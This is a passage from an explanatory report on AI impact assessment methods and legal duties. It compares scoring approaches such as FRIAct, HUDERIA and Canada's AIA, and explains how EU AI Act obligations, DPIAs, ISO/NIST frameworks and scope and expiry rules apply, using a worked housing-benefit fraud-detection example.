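HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's AI impact assessment, does not prescribe a scoring method. It starts with a context analysis, which covers the AI system's purpose, design and deployment and identifies low-risk systems that can skip the remaining steps. For other systems, the team may consult affected people, then rates each potential harm for scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plans how to address it. An earlier draft included a mechanism for combining the ratings, but the final text lets the authorities or the project team choose a numerical method, a verbal one or a mixture.

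The analysis of context includes "zero questions" about whether to build or deploy the system at all. These include whether existing processes would solve the problem better, whether the effects would be equitable across groups, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to manage the risks. The housing office would have to answer the first question with its comparison between the model and random checks, and the second with its two rates.

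The second method, FRIAct, relies heavily on arithmetic. Researchers from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and Bocconi University designed it for the FRIA that the AI Act requires. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, combine a questionnaire about the whole system with a matrix that scores each right in the EU Charter separately. The questionnaire averages its sections into an indicator from 1 to 10, which the method then rescales to a percentage. In the matrix, assessors give each right scores from 1 to 10 for intensity (how bad the worst case would be), effort of remediation and likelihood. After deployment they add a score for robustness, which is 10 minus the system's accuracy in tenths. The calculation for each right is:

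- severity = (intensity + effort of remediation) ÷ 2
- probability = likelihood before deployment, or (likelihood + robustness) ÷ 2 afterwards
- impact significance = severity × probability
- final score = 0.3 × questionnaire percentage + 0.7 × impact significance

A right with a final score below 50 passes. From 50 up to 75, the organisation must add safeguards or monitoring before it proceeds, and at 75 or more it must rethink the system. Some "blocking" answers in the questionnaire halt the assessment whatever the other scores, such as an answer that nobody can override the system's decisions. The researchers call the 30/70 weights arbitrary and the thresholds a starting point.

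The researchers tried the method on LoanLens, a fictitious bank's system that scores loan applicants and lets staff question a chatbot about them. It passed easily, with scores between 12.1 and 13.5 before deployment and between 16.5 and 18.6 afterwards. These low scores depend on the team giving every right the minimum likelihood of 1, which they did because a human makes the final decision. Yet the design requires the scoring model to be right in only 80% of lending decisions, and the researchers give no evidence of how many of its mistakes a loan officer would catch. The nine rights they scored also did not include non-discrimination, although they had named foreigners, women and people with disabilities as groups that might suffer from bias.

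The thresholds are also very hard to reach. The team rated human dignity 10 for intensity, because a wrongful refusal could gravely damage a person's sense of worth, and 2 for remediation effort. Even if the likelihood were 9, "almost certain" on the scale, the final score would be 47.1 and the system would pass. With the same questionnaire result, a right would need an impact significance of 94 out of 100 to reach 75.

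In the housing example, the final score depends heavily on how the assessor reads the likelihood scale. Suppose the office stops payments during checks and the questionnaire indicator is 4. For non-discrimination, an assessor might choose an intensity of 8 and a remediation effort of 6, which gives a severity of 7. The model is certain to wrongly flag some members of the minority group in any given year, so the assessor could rate the likelihood at 10. The final score would then be 61, which calls for safeguards. But each honest claim from the group has only a 7.2% chance of being wrongly flagged. An assessor thinking of that chance might rate the likelihood at 3, and the score would be 27, which passes comfortably.

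Measuring the model after deployment could make the assessment worse. The housing model is 95% accurate, mostly because nearly all claims are honest. Its robustness score would therefore be 1, the lowest on the scale, and averaging that with a likelihood of 10 would cut the final score from 61 to 39. The model would then pass without the safeguards required at 61, even though its accuracy has almost no bearing on the disparity.

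### The case for numbers and the case against

The best argument for a points system is that the same answers always produce the same level. In *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Dawn Hall, an adviser at the Treasury Board, told Kaye that the scoring matches the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. A department that answers honestly cannot get lighter requirements by describing its system in more reassuring terms. Points also make an assessment easier to audit. Anyone can find the contradiction in the employment insurance assessment because each answer is listed separately with its points.

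Scoring is also quick. The online form for the older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* told users to allow at least 35 minutes. A full HUDERIA exercise, with a mixed team and perhaps meetings with affected people, would take far longer. For an organisation with a hundred systems, even a crude method is worth having if it quickly picks out the ten most worrying ones.

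But assessors using the same formula can still make different judgements about what to enter. In FRIAct, if the algorithm learns from data, the assessor may choose any risk level from 4 to 10, so two careful teams could differ by six points on that one question. Cosentini and colleagues call their approach replicable, but they report only their own assessment of a system they invented. Benoit Deshaies, who directs the Treasury Board's work on responsible AI, acknowledged to Kaye that the quality of Canadian assessments varies, though he thought it had improved. He suggested that IT staff without a background in law or social impacts may be ill-equipped to complete them alone.

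Numerical scores also look more precise than they are. Before deployment, LoanLens scores 13.5 for human dignity and 12.1 for the right to marry and found a family, and it is hard to say what the difference of 1.4 measures. Mantelero points out that a sensor can measure the temperature of a room but nothing can measure discrimination in that way. He would have experts rate likelihood and severity as low, medium, high or very high, and combine the two ratings in a grid for each right. He prefers four levels partly because they leave assessors no middle option. Labels still depend on judgement, and an expert who writes "medium" may be just as wrong as one who writes 5, but assessors won't be tempted to multiply labels and report the result to one decimal place.

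People might also choose their answers to reach a lower level. The older Canadian form displayed the score and level on the page and kept the answers only in the user's browser, and people were invited to use it as often as they needed. These features suit a planning tool, but they would also let a team find out which answer lowered the level without leaving a record of earlier attempts. They don't show that departments choose answers this way, but the employment insurance case suggests that one debatable answer can be enough to lower the level.

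Point scores seem well suited to deciding how much scrutiny a system should get, especially if doubtful cases are moved up to the next level. They are much less suited to deciding whether to deploy it, because the official making that decision needs to know who will be harmed and how, which a total score doesn't show.

### Whether one thing can offset another

| Method | What it combines | What can rule a system out |
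|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIA | All risks, in one score, with 15% off for enough safeguards | No score does |
| FRIAct | A separate score for each right, with 30% from the questionnaire | A score of 75 or more, or a blocking answer |
| HUDERIA | Whatever the team chooses | Risks that outweigh the benefits, or incompatibility with human rights |
| Mantelero | Likelihood and severity for each right, never several rights together | An unacceptable remaining risk to any right, unless a competing interest prevails |

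Adding up harms to different rights is the hardest of these practices to defend. Mantelero argues that the law treats each right independently, so a discriminatory credit-scoring system does not become acceptable because it protects personal data well. FRIAct's matrix follows this principle, but its questionnaire averages the scores for different sections. After deployment, LoanLens scored 10, the worst possible, for ownership and control, but averaged only 4.1 across all seven sections.

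It is less clear whether benefits can offset harms. Mantelero allows some weighing of competing interests under the ordinary legal balancing test, but only after the assessor has rated the impact on each right. He does not accept efficiency alone as a justification. For example, proof that tracking drivers in real time makes traffic management cheaper would not change the effect on the drivers' rights. The Council of Europe goes further and has teams ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks, much as California's privacy rules do for businesses. It also has them ask whether the use is incompatible with respect for human rights. If they conclude that it is, the use is ruled out, however large the benefits. But the guidance does not list incompatible uses, and a team that is keen on its system may never judge it incompatible.

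A benefits office has to weigh the burden on honest claimants against the need to catch fraud. Even random checks would put 1,940 honest claims under investigation, so an absolute bar on burdening honest people would end all fraud control. The 600 frauds are a good reason to investigate some claimants, but they do not by themselves justify investigating the minority group at more than two and a half times the rate of everyone else. If the group is an ethnic minority, EU equality law would generally require the office to show that the difference is a necessary and proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

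Safeguards can justify a lower rating only if they act on the harm being rated. Canada's deduction doesn't meet this condition because it applies to the whole score, whichever safeguards earned the points. The housing office could earn points for a good audit trail and reach a lower level without protecting any honest claimants from harm. HUDERIA instead ranks responses in order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position and, as a last resort, compensate them. Mantelero would count only measures that make a harm less likely, since softening its consequences means accepting some damage to the right. That seems too strict here, because a family that keeps its rent money during a check is much better off than one that loses it, and the rating should reflect this.

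### A decision on the housing-benefit model

The office could rate the two main harms to the minority group separately, using labels. These ratings are only illustrative, but they show what a total would hide.

| Harm to the minority group | If payments stop during checks | If payments continue |
|---|---|---|
| Missed rent and possible eviction | Very high | Low |
| Unequal burden of investigation | High | High |

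Continuing to pay claimants addresses the first harm but not the second. It would lower a combined rating, and an official who saw only that rating might approve deployment. An official who sees the ratings side by side can tell that the safeguard is worth having but the model still isn't ready.

The office should next ask whether it needs the disparity to catch fraud. Suppose the vendor removes an input that records how many families share an address. The new version finds 570 frauds instead of 600, wrongful flags in the minority group fall from 560 to 300, and the rate of wrongful flags for everyone else stays at 2.7%. The office could then hardly call the original disparity necessary, because keeping the old version would catch 30 more frauds but lead to 260 more wrongful investigations in the group. If no such version exists, the office should reconsider matching claims against tax records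 or using random checks before it accepts the model as it is.

The office should also set its limit before it sees the test results, while nobody knows which figure would let the project through. It might cap any group's wrongful-flag rate at 1.5 times the rate for everyone else. The original model would fail at 2.7 times, and the revised one would pass at 1.4. The 1.5 limit is as arbitrary as FRIAct's 75, but it applies to a single harm that the office can count, and recovered money or good record-keeping can't offset that harm.

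## How assessments fit the risk-management duties in law and standards

The housing office can set its own limit on wrongful flags, but under the AI Act much of the work of meeting it falls to the vendor. The Act gives providers duties about the product and deployers duties about its use, and the contents of an impact assessment are split between the two. If the housing-benefit model counts as high-risk because it affects access to public benefits, the vendor is the provider and the office is the deployer.

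### The provider's risk management system

Article 9 requires the vendor to run a risk management system, a continuous process that lasts as long as the product does. It has four steps, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. The vendor might note that it trained the model on old investigations, which may have concentrated on the minority group.
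2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The vendor would work out how often the model flags honest claims in each group, and consider what happens if investigators treat a flag as proof of guilt.
3. Evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after release. Several cities might report, for example, that scores jump whenever local rents rise.
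4. Adopt measures to address the risks.

The fourth step covers only risks found in the first, so read literally, it leaves out misuse. A later paragraph of the article closes most of that gap by requiring the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks from the earlier steps through design, as far as technically feasible.

Article 9 requires the provider to address risks through design first, then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The housing model's vendor would first consider removing the input that records how many families share an address. It could then add a monthly count of flags by group, and finally a warning in the manual that large shared households tend to get high scores. The warning would cost by far the least, but under Article 9 it cannot replace a feasible design change.

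The residual risk must then be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 does not define "acceptable", so the provider first decides what is acceptable, and a regulator or notified body may disagree later. The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The vendor, like the office, therefore has to choose a limit before it sees the results, though their limits may differ. A vendor that tolerates a threefold difference between groups would pass the original model, whose ratio is 2.7, but the model would fail the office's limit of 1.5.

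Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. It is unlikely to cover the office's decisions to stop payments during checks or to employ five investigators instead of ten. Yet a family could lose its flat because its payments were stopped. That harm depends on the deployer, who should address it in the FRIA.

The two exercises should still overlap, since Article 9 also requires the provider to consider fundamental rights. Mantelero notes that rights assessment is part of several of the Act's procedures besides Article 27. He argues that the FRIA must fit with the other risk assessments required of AI operators, starting with the conformity assessment.

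### What the provider records and what the deployer receives

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, starting with the system's purpose, its version and how it interacts with other software. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, later items include the system's limitations, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and how the provider identifies and reduces risks to rights and risks of discrimination. Providers must keep the file for ten years. The file would cover most of the questions in ISO/IEC 42005 about data and models.

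The housing office may never see the file, because Article 11 does not entitle customers to a copy. The file is meant to let national authorities and notified bodies check compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the July amendments, the Commission must create a shorter, simplified version that small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" can use, and notified bodies must accept it.

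The office does receive the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to state the intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider has tested and expects, and any foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may put rights at risk. They must also describe the human oversight measures and the maintenance that the system needs. But the provider has to include the two items that matter most in the housing case only "when appropriate": performance for particular groups and information about the training data.

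The provider and deployer share responsibility for human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against over-trusting it, and override or stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The vendor might display the three inputs that contributed most to each score and advise that a trained officer read every flagged claim. But the vendor doesn't know that each officer has about eight flagged claims a week on top of other work, so only the office can judge whether the advice is realistic.

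Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, data management, risk management and incident reporting, with named people responsible. This affects the impact assessment indirectly, because if the vendor has no procedure for telling customers about a new version, the office may go on relying on figures for the old one. Providers may scale these procedures to their organisation's size, as long as the procedures stay rigorous enough for the system to comply. The Omnibus kept that rule and added a mention of small and mid-sized firms.

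### The deployer's duties and the flow of information back

Under Article 26, the office must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, also lists duties to monitor the system and, if a risk appears, to inform the relevant parties and suspend use. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also tell workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Those workers would probably include investigators whose caseload the model sets.

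Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Much of that data can come only from deployers, so their monitoring supports this duty. Step three of Article 9 also depends on the data collected under Article 72. If the housing office investigates only flagged claims, it can report 1,400 wrongful flags to the vendor but none of the 600 frauds that the model missed. The vendor would then learn about only one kind of error and could easily overcorrect for it.

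The table shows where each element of an assessment belongs. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the provider's data.

| Assessment element | Provider's responsibility | Deployer's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and intended use | Articles 11 and 13 | Articles 26 and 27(1)(a) |
| Foreseeable misuse | Articles 9 and 13 | Monitoring under Article 26 |
| System description and version | Article 11 and Annex IV | Own process only, Article 27(1)(a) |
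| Training data and their quality | Articles 10 and 11; Article 13 when appropriate | None |
| Input data in use | Specifications under Article 13 when appropriate | Article 26, where the deployer controls the data |
| Accuracy, overall and by group | Articles 11 and 13 | None before use |
| Deployment setting | Presumable context only, Article 9 | Article 27(1)(a) and (b) |
| Affected people | Children and other vulnerable groups, Article 9 | Article 27(1)(c) |
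| Harms | Article 9 | Article 27(1)(d) |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Articles 26 and 27(1)(e) |
| Other safeguards | Articles 9 and 17 | Response and complaints, Article 27(1)(f) |
| Acceptance of residual risk | Article 9 | None |
| Monitoring after release | Article 72 | Article 26 |

The vendor must judge that the residual risk is acceptable before selling the model. Article 27 does not require the office to make the same judgement, even though the office knows which families the model will affect.

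### When the provider discloses little

Article 27(1)(d) requires the deployer to assess specific risks of harm "taking into account the information given by the provider". Suppose the vendor's manual gives only the overall share of honest claims that the model wrongly flags, 3.6%. The office knows that the minority group makes about 7,760 honest claims a year, so it predicts 280 wrongful flags. Random checks would put 388 of the group's honest claims under investigation, so the office would conclude in its FRIA that the model protects the group. In fact the model will wrongly flag 560, more than random checks would investigate, so the conclusion is wrong even though the office's arithmetic is correct.

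Article 27 does not require the office to wait for better information. The office could name the group, state a risk and fill in every heading of the FRIA, and the regulator would see no obvious sign that anything was wrong. The vendor may have broken Article 13 by withholding the rates for each group, but it could use the phrase "when appropriate" to dispute this.

Article 27, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, also lets deployers rely on a provider's existing assessment in similar cases. This could help if the vendor has measured the disparity in a comparable city. It could also produce dozens of nearly identical FRIAs written by people who have never seen the offices concerned. Although a vendor can use one description of its model for all its customers, it cannot know which customers stop payments during a check.

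A customer that rebuilds a system has a stronger claim to information than one that only uses it. If a firm modifies someone else's system so that it becomes high-risk, the firm becomes the provider. Under Article 25 as amended, the original provider must then supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The vendor must also agree in writing with its own suppliers on the information and access it needs, although suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. An office that buys the finished product is not owed any of these duties.

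The office's best protection is probably the contract. Before it signs, when it has much more bargaining power than it will afterward, it can insist on error rates by group, notice of new versions and a trial on its own past claims.

A trial is harder to run if the minority is an ethnic group, because EU law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The Omnibus inserted Article 4a, which lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must restrict access to the ethnic data, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards. Because the office can't share the ethnic data with the vendor, it could send old claims to the vendor's service without them, get the scores back, and compare them across groups on its own computers. Article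 4a permits this test but doesn't require it.

### The data protection assessment and the FRIA

Under the GDPR, the housing office would normally also need a DPIA, because the model processes personal data on a large scale to select people for investigation. The two assessments cover many of the same topics.

| | DPIA, GDPR Article 35 | FRIA, AI Act Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The organisation that decides why and how to process the data | Certain deployers of high-risk AI |
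| Subject | Processing of personal data | Use of the AI system |
| Rights covered | All rights that the processing may affect | All fundamental rights |
| Necessity and proportionality | Required | No separate item |
| Human oversight | No separate item | Required |
| Views of affected people | Sought where appropriate | Not required |
| Regulator | Consulted if a high risk would remain | Receives the results in every ordinary case |

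The GDPR requires a DPIA to consider risks such as discrimination as well as privacy, so it can overlap with a FRIA. The two differ in scope when a system uses no personal data. A model that ranks neighbourhoods for inspection from aggregate figures might need no DPIA, yet it could still discriminate. A FRIA would cover that risk if the model were high-risk and the deployer were one of those required to carry out a FRIA.

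The older document, the DPIA, is better in one respect, because the office must assess in it whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. That means considering the 600 frauds and the option of matching claims against tax records. But the DPIA need not set out how often the office will use the model or who will oversee its output. Both assessments depend on the vendor's manual, because Article 26 requires deployers to use the Article 13 information for their DPIA too.

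Before July 2026, Article 27(4) required the FRIA to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the article's obligations, but did not specify how. Under the new wording, according to the Future of Life Institute copy, the deployer may either cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or include the relevant parts. Article 27(5) now requires the AI Office's template to allow both, where relevant. The same applies to the equivalent assessment under the EU's data protection rules for police and criminal justice.

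These changes reduce repeated writing without changing the substance of the duties. The deployer can use them only where the DPIA already meets an obligation in Article 27. If the housing office's DPIA names the minority group and states how often its members are wrongly flagged, the FRIA can refer to that passage for points (c) and (d). A passage about passwords and storage periods would not cover those points. The office would still have to write about human oversight unless the DPIA already covered it.

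The deployer has to send the completed FRIA template to the market surveillance authority, but the new text doesn't expressly require the deployer to attach the DPIA. The authority could therefore receive a form with "see DPIA, section 4" as the entry for harm and have to ask for the document. Copying the relevant passage into the FRIA avoids this and takes a minute or two longer.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

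Many organisations will do this work within a general management standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage AI. Its clause 6.1.4 requires a process for assessing the potential consequences of AI systems for individuals, groups and societies. The process must cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of the technical and social setting and the law that applies there. The organisation must document the result and consider it in its wider risk assessment. Clause 8.4 requires it to carry out the assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

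An annex adds controls on the assessment process, on records, and on effects on individuals, groups and society. An organisation can omit an annex control if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability, but it cannot drop the clauses and keep its certificate.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an auditor found a working management system within a stated scope, which the organisation chooses. It doesn't show that the auditor agreed with any particular assessment. The vendor's certificate might cover the department that makes its payroll software but not the fraud model, so the housing office should read the scope before relying on the certificate.

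The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a looser approach in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document first released in January 2023. Its four functions are Govern (policies and responsibility), Map (establishing the context and likely impacts), Measure (testing and tracking the risks), and Manage (deciding what to do about them).

Map covers most of what an impact assessment contains. The organisation records the system's purpose, users and setting, compares its expected benefits and costs with suitable benchmarks, and examines risks from third-party software and data. It then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society. By the end of Map, it should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. The housing office, for example, would compare the model with random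 checks before negotiating a price.

Under Manage, the organisation uses test results to revisit whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. It ranks the risks and chooses to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also documents the residual risks to buyers and users, considers workable non-AI alternatives, and arranges a way to switch off a system that performs badly. Manage describes the decision more fully than Article 27 does. It also covers benefits, as Mantelero notes when discussing how different approaches weigh risk. But the framework is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it, and an organisation can claim to use it after adopting only a few of its parts.

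### European harmonised standards

Following ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 42005 does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A presumption of conformity means that authorities start by assuming that a system meets the legal requirements a standard covers. Only a harmonised standard can provide it, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and their references must appear in the EU's Official Journal. Following the two ISO standards may still be useful evidence of careful work. AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the technical references in non-binding guidance meant to help until harmonised standards are ready.

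The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard was in place and the rest were still in development.

That one standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it offers a clearer way to show conformity with the Act, especially Article 17. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the necessary decision. A vendor that follows EN 18286 should have sound procedures for testing and documentation, but following the standard creates no presumption that the housing model's risks are acceptable.

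Even the presumption about quality management is slightly uncertain. In its 2025 request for the standards, the European Commission said the presumption applied to Articles 9 to 15, which do not cover quality management. The Omnibus, however, requires the Commission to request standards that support a presumption of conformity with Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's high-risk chapter, and Section 3 includes the quality management article, Article 17. The wider reading will probably prevail, because the Commission would otherwise seem to have had little reason to cite EN 18286.

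The most important standard for impact assessment is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026, and the German standards body DIN (2026) ran its public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November. The draft follows the sequence of Article 9, from identifying hazards to judging the overall residual risk, and has the provider keep the results in a risk management file. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to organisations themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 is broader, because a company can use it to manage its own commercial and legal exposure as well as harm to outsiders.

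The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify any acceptable levels. This is reasonable because the standard has to cover uses as different as exam marking and border control, and no committee of engineers could sensibly set one tolerable rate of discrimination for all of them. But a vendor could follow the standard with a limit of 3 while the housing office insists on 1.5. An annex on fundamental rights discusses how to set criteria for interference with rights, but it is "informative", the term standards use for advice rather than requirements.

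CEN and CENELEC may publish the final version quickly. In October 2025 they decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. If the risk management draft takes this route, a good objection from a human rights body could be accepted in principle and still be missing from the text that vendors use in December 2027. The process has also been criticised over transparency. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, had asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are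 made.

No harmonised standard covers the FRIA. If the vendor eventually meets every standard on the Commission's list, the presumption of conformity will cover only its product. The housing office will still have to show that it assessed its own use of that product.

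## Which systems need an assessment, and when it goes out of date

The vendor and the housing office need to divide up the assessment work only if the law covers their system, and their assessment is useful only while it still describes that system. Before a system runs, a deployment gate therefore has to check whether it needs an assessment and, if so, whether the one on file is current, meaning that it has not expired and still describes the version and use in question. In most regimes, the organisation that wants to sell or use the system makes both judgements itself.

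### The EU's list and the exemption from it

Annex III of the AI Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only specific uses are high-risk. For example, the list includes a university's admissions software but not its timetabling software.

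The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the list. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, according to the Commission's official online copy of *Article 6*, but the draft appeared only on 19 May. Businesses could suggest changes until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The Commission seems not to have adopted a final version by early December.

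Under the draft, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a provider can't take a system off the list by requiring a person to approve its output. Splitting the system into harmless-looking modules doesn't work either if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. The European Commission treats a general-purpose assistant as high-risk if its sales material presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

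The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The housing model's vendor would be unwise to rely on the argument that its product falls outside the list because it only picks claims for checking, since the check is meant to establish whether the claimant is entitled to the money.

A listed system can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm. It must meet one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates with examples:

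- (a) it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- (b) it improves the result of a completed human activity, such as by pointing out contradictions in a finished decision;
- (c) it detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as one teacher's unusual grading, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
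- (d) it performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits case.

The Commission's view is that a provider that meets one of the exemption's conditions does not have to show separately that the risk is low. The exemption therefore depends on the kind of task rather than the amount of harm. However, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly and would refuse the exemption to a system that materially influences decisions. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders could qualify, but not if it also labelled them "useful" or "less useful", because that is a judgement about the evidence. Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

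A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or economic situation. The housing model cannot be exempt because it scores claimants on how likely they are to be committing fraud. The rule also covers profiling of staff. A tool that checks recruitment decisions for inconsistency might meet condition (c), but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

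The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. The Commission expects the provider's written reasons to cover the system's intended purpose, why the system falls within Annex III, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. This list does not include a description of possible harm. A regulator can reclassify the system later, but until then the exemption removes the provider's duties and the deployer's, including any FRIA. A provider that wrongly applies the exemption can therefore leave every deployer of the system without an assessment.

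### Who has to write a FRIA

Most deployers of high-risk systems do not have to write a FRIA. Article 27 (Future of Life Institute copy) applies to public bodies and private providers of public services when they use any Annex III system other than one for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any organisation that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI therefore needs a FRIA, but a car insurer that sets premiums by algorithm does not.

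Most private employers do not have to assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights. If a supermarket chain and a public hospital buy the same tool for ranking job applicants, only the hospital has to do the assessment, even if the chain uses the tool on a hundred times as many people. The best reason for the distinction is that people cannot go elsewhere when a public authority treats them badly, but this reason is weaker in recruitment, because an applicant may find that every large employer in town uses the same tool. The supermarket's vendor would still have the provider's duties, but nobody would have to examine how the supermarket uses the scores.

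Some boundaries are also unclear. The Act does not define a private provider of public services, but its preamble mentions education, healthcare, social services and housing, so a private clinic may well be covered. The Commission's draft guidelines would be hard for a bank to apply when it lends to sole traders. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, whose credit scores are in scope, but it also concludes that scoring the owner of a small business that is not a legal entity, using only business data, is not evaluating a natural person.

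### How much the AI has to contribute

American policy combines a general definition with a list. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, or critical infrastructure. The memo also lists 15 categories in which agencies must presume that AI is high-impact, from medical diagnosis to hiring federal staff. To rebut the presumption, an official must send written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, who can revisit the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each decision, unless other law or policy prevents it.

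The presumption is weaker than it looks because it covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and whether a system does so is the point most likely to be disputed. If a federal agency used the housing model, the score would plainly be a principal basis for opening an investigation, but not for refusing benefit, because an investigator gathers evidence first. An agency that considered only the refusal could conclude that the model was not high-impact, and would overlook the 1,400 honest claims under investigation.

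Canada avoids this argument by covering systems that contribute to a decision at any point. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that give an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of a client's file, even if the officer makes the final decision. It counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, and lists estimating the probability of fraud among its examples, so the directive would clearly cover the housing model. The directive also covers simple rule-based software if the rules replace or assist judgement. A program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age limit is out of scope.

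Canada's directive applies this broad test to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own legislation. Canada is stricter than the United States about pilot projects. A Canadian pilot needs an assessment if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. An American agency can exempt a pilot from the minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, but the agency must still follow those practices where practicable.

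Human involvement matters most under California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026. They require businesses above certain size thresholds to assess several kinds of data processing, including the use of automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The technology counts only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business does not need an assessment on this ground if someone who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The business may still need one for another reason, such as selling personal data.

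If a recruiter reads the ranking tool's scores before choosing candidates, that does not affect whether the tool is on the EU's list or covered by Canada's directive, but it could take the tool out of California's rules on automated decisions. California's approach gives businesses an incentive to give people real authority over decisions, but also to claim they have done so when they haven't, and an inspector would have to watch the recruiters at work to tell the difference.

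### Expiry dates, changes and monitoring

An assessment can lapse after a fixed term or when something changes, or it can remain valid for as long as monitoring finds no problem. A fixed term is the easiest rule to enforce because an inspector or a computer program only has to compare two dates. New York City requires a bias audit of certain hiring tools within the year before use, and Colorado's repealed law would have required annual assessments. But a system can change before the term ends. If the housing office assesses its model in January and the vendor replaces it in March, an annual assessment would remain formally valid for ten months while describing a model no longer in use.

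A rule based on change would require a new assessment for the new model in March, provided somebody notices the change and judges it important. Such rules work less well for gradual change. If rents rise by 4% a year, no single month stands out, yet after five years the model may be treating ordinary rents as suspicious. Monitoring can detect this, but only in what the office measures. An office that counts wrongful flags every month but never breaks them down by group could miss a growing disparity between groups.

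| Rule | Fixed interval | Change that requires action | Systems already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU FRIA | None | Deployer considers an element out of date | Mostly exempt until the design changes significantly |
| EU conformity assessment | None if the provider assesses itself | Substantial modification | Mostly exempt until the design changes significantly |
| M-25-21 | Agency sets a schedule | Significant modification | Covered |
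| Canada's directive | Department sets a schedule | Change in scope or functionality | Exempt if from before April 2020, until significantly modified |
| California's regulations | Review at least every three years | Material change; update within 45 days | Assessment due by 31 December 2027 |

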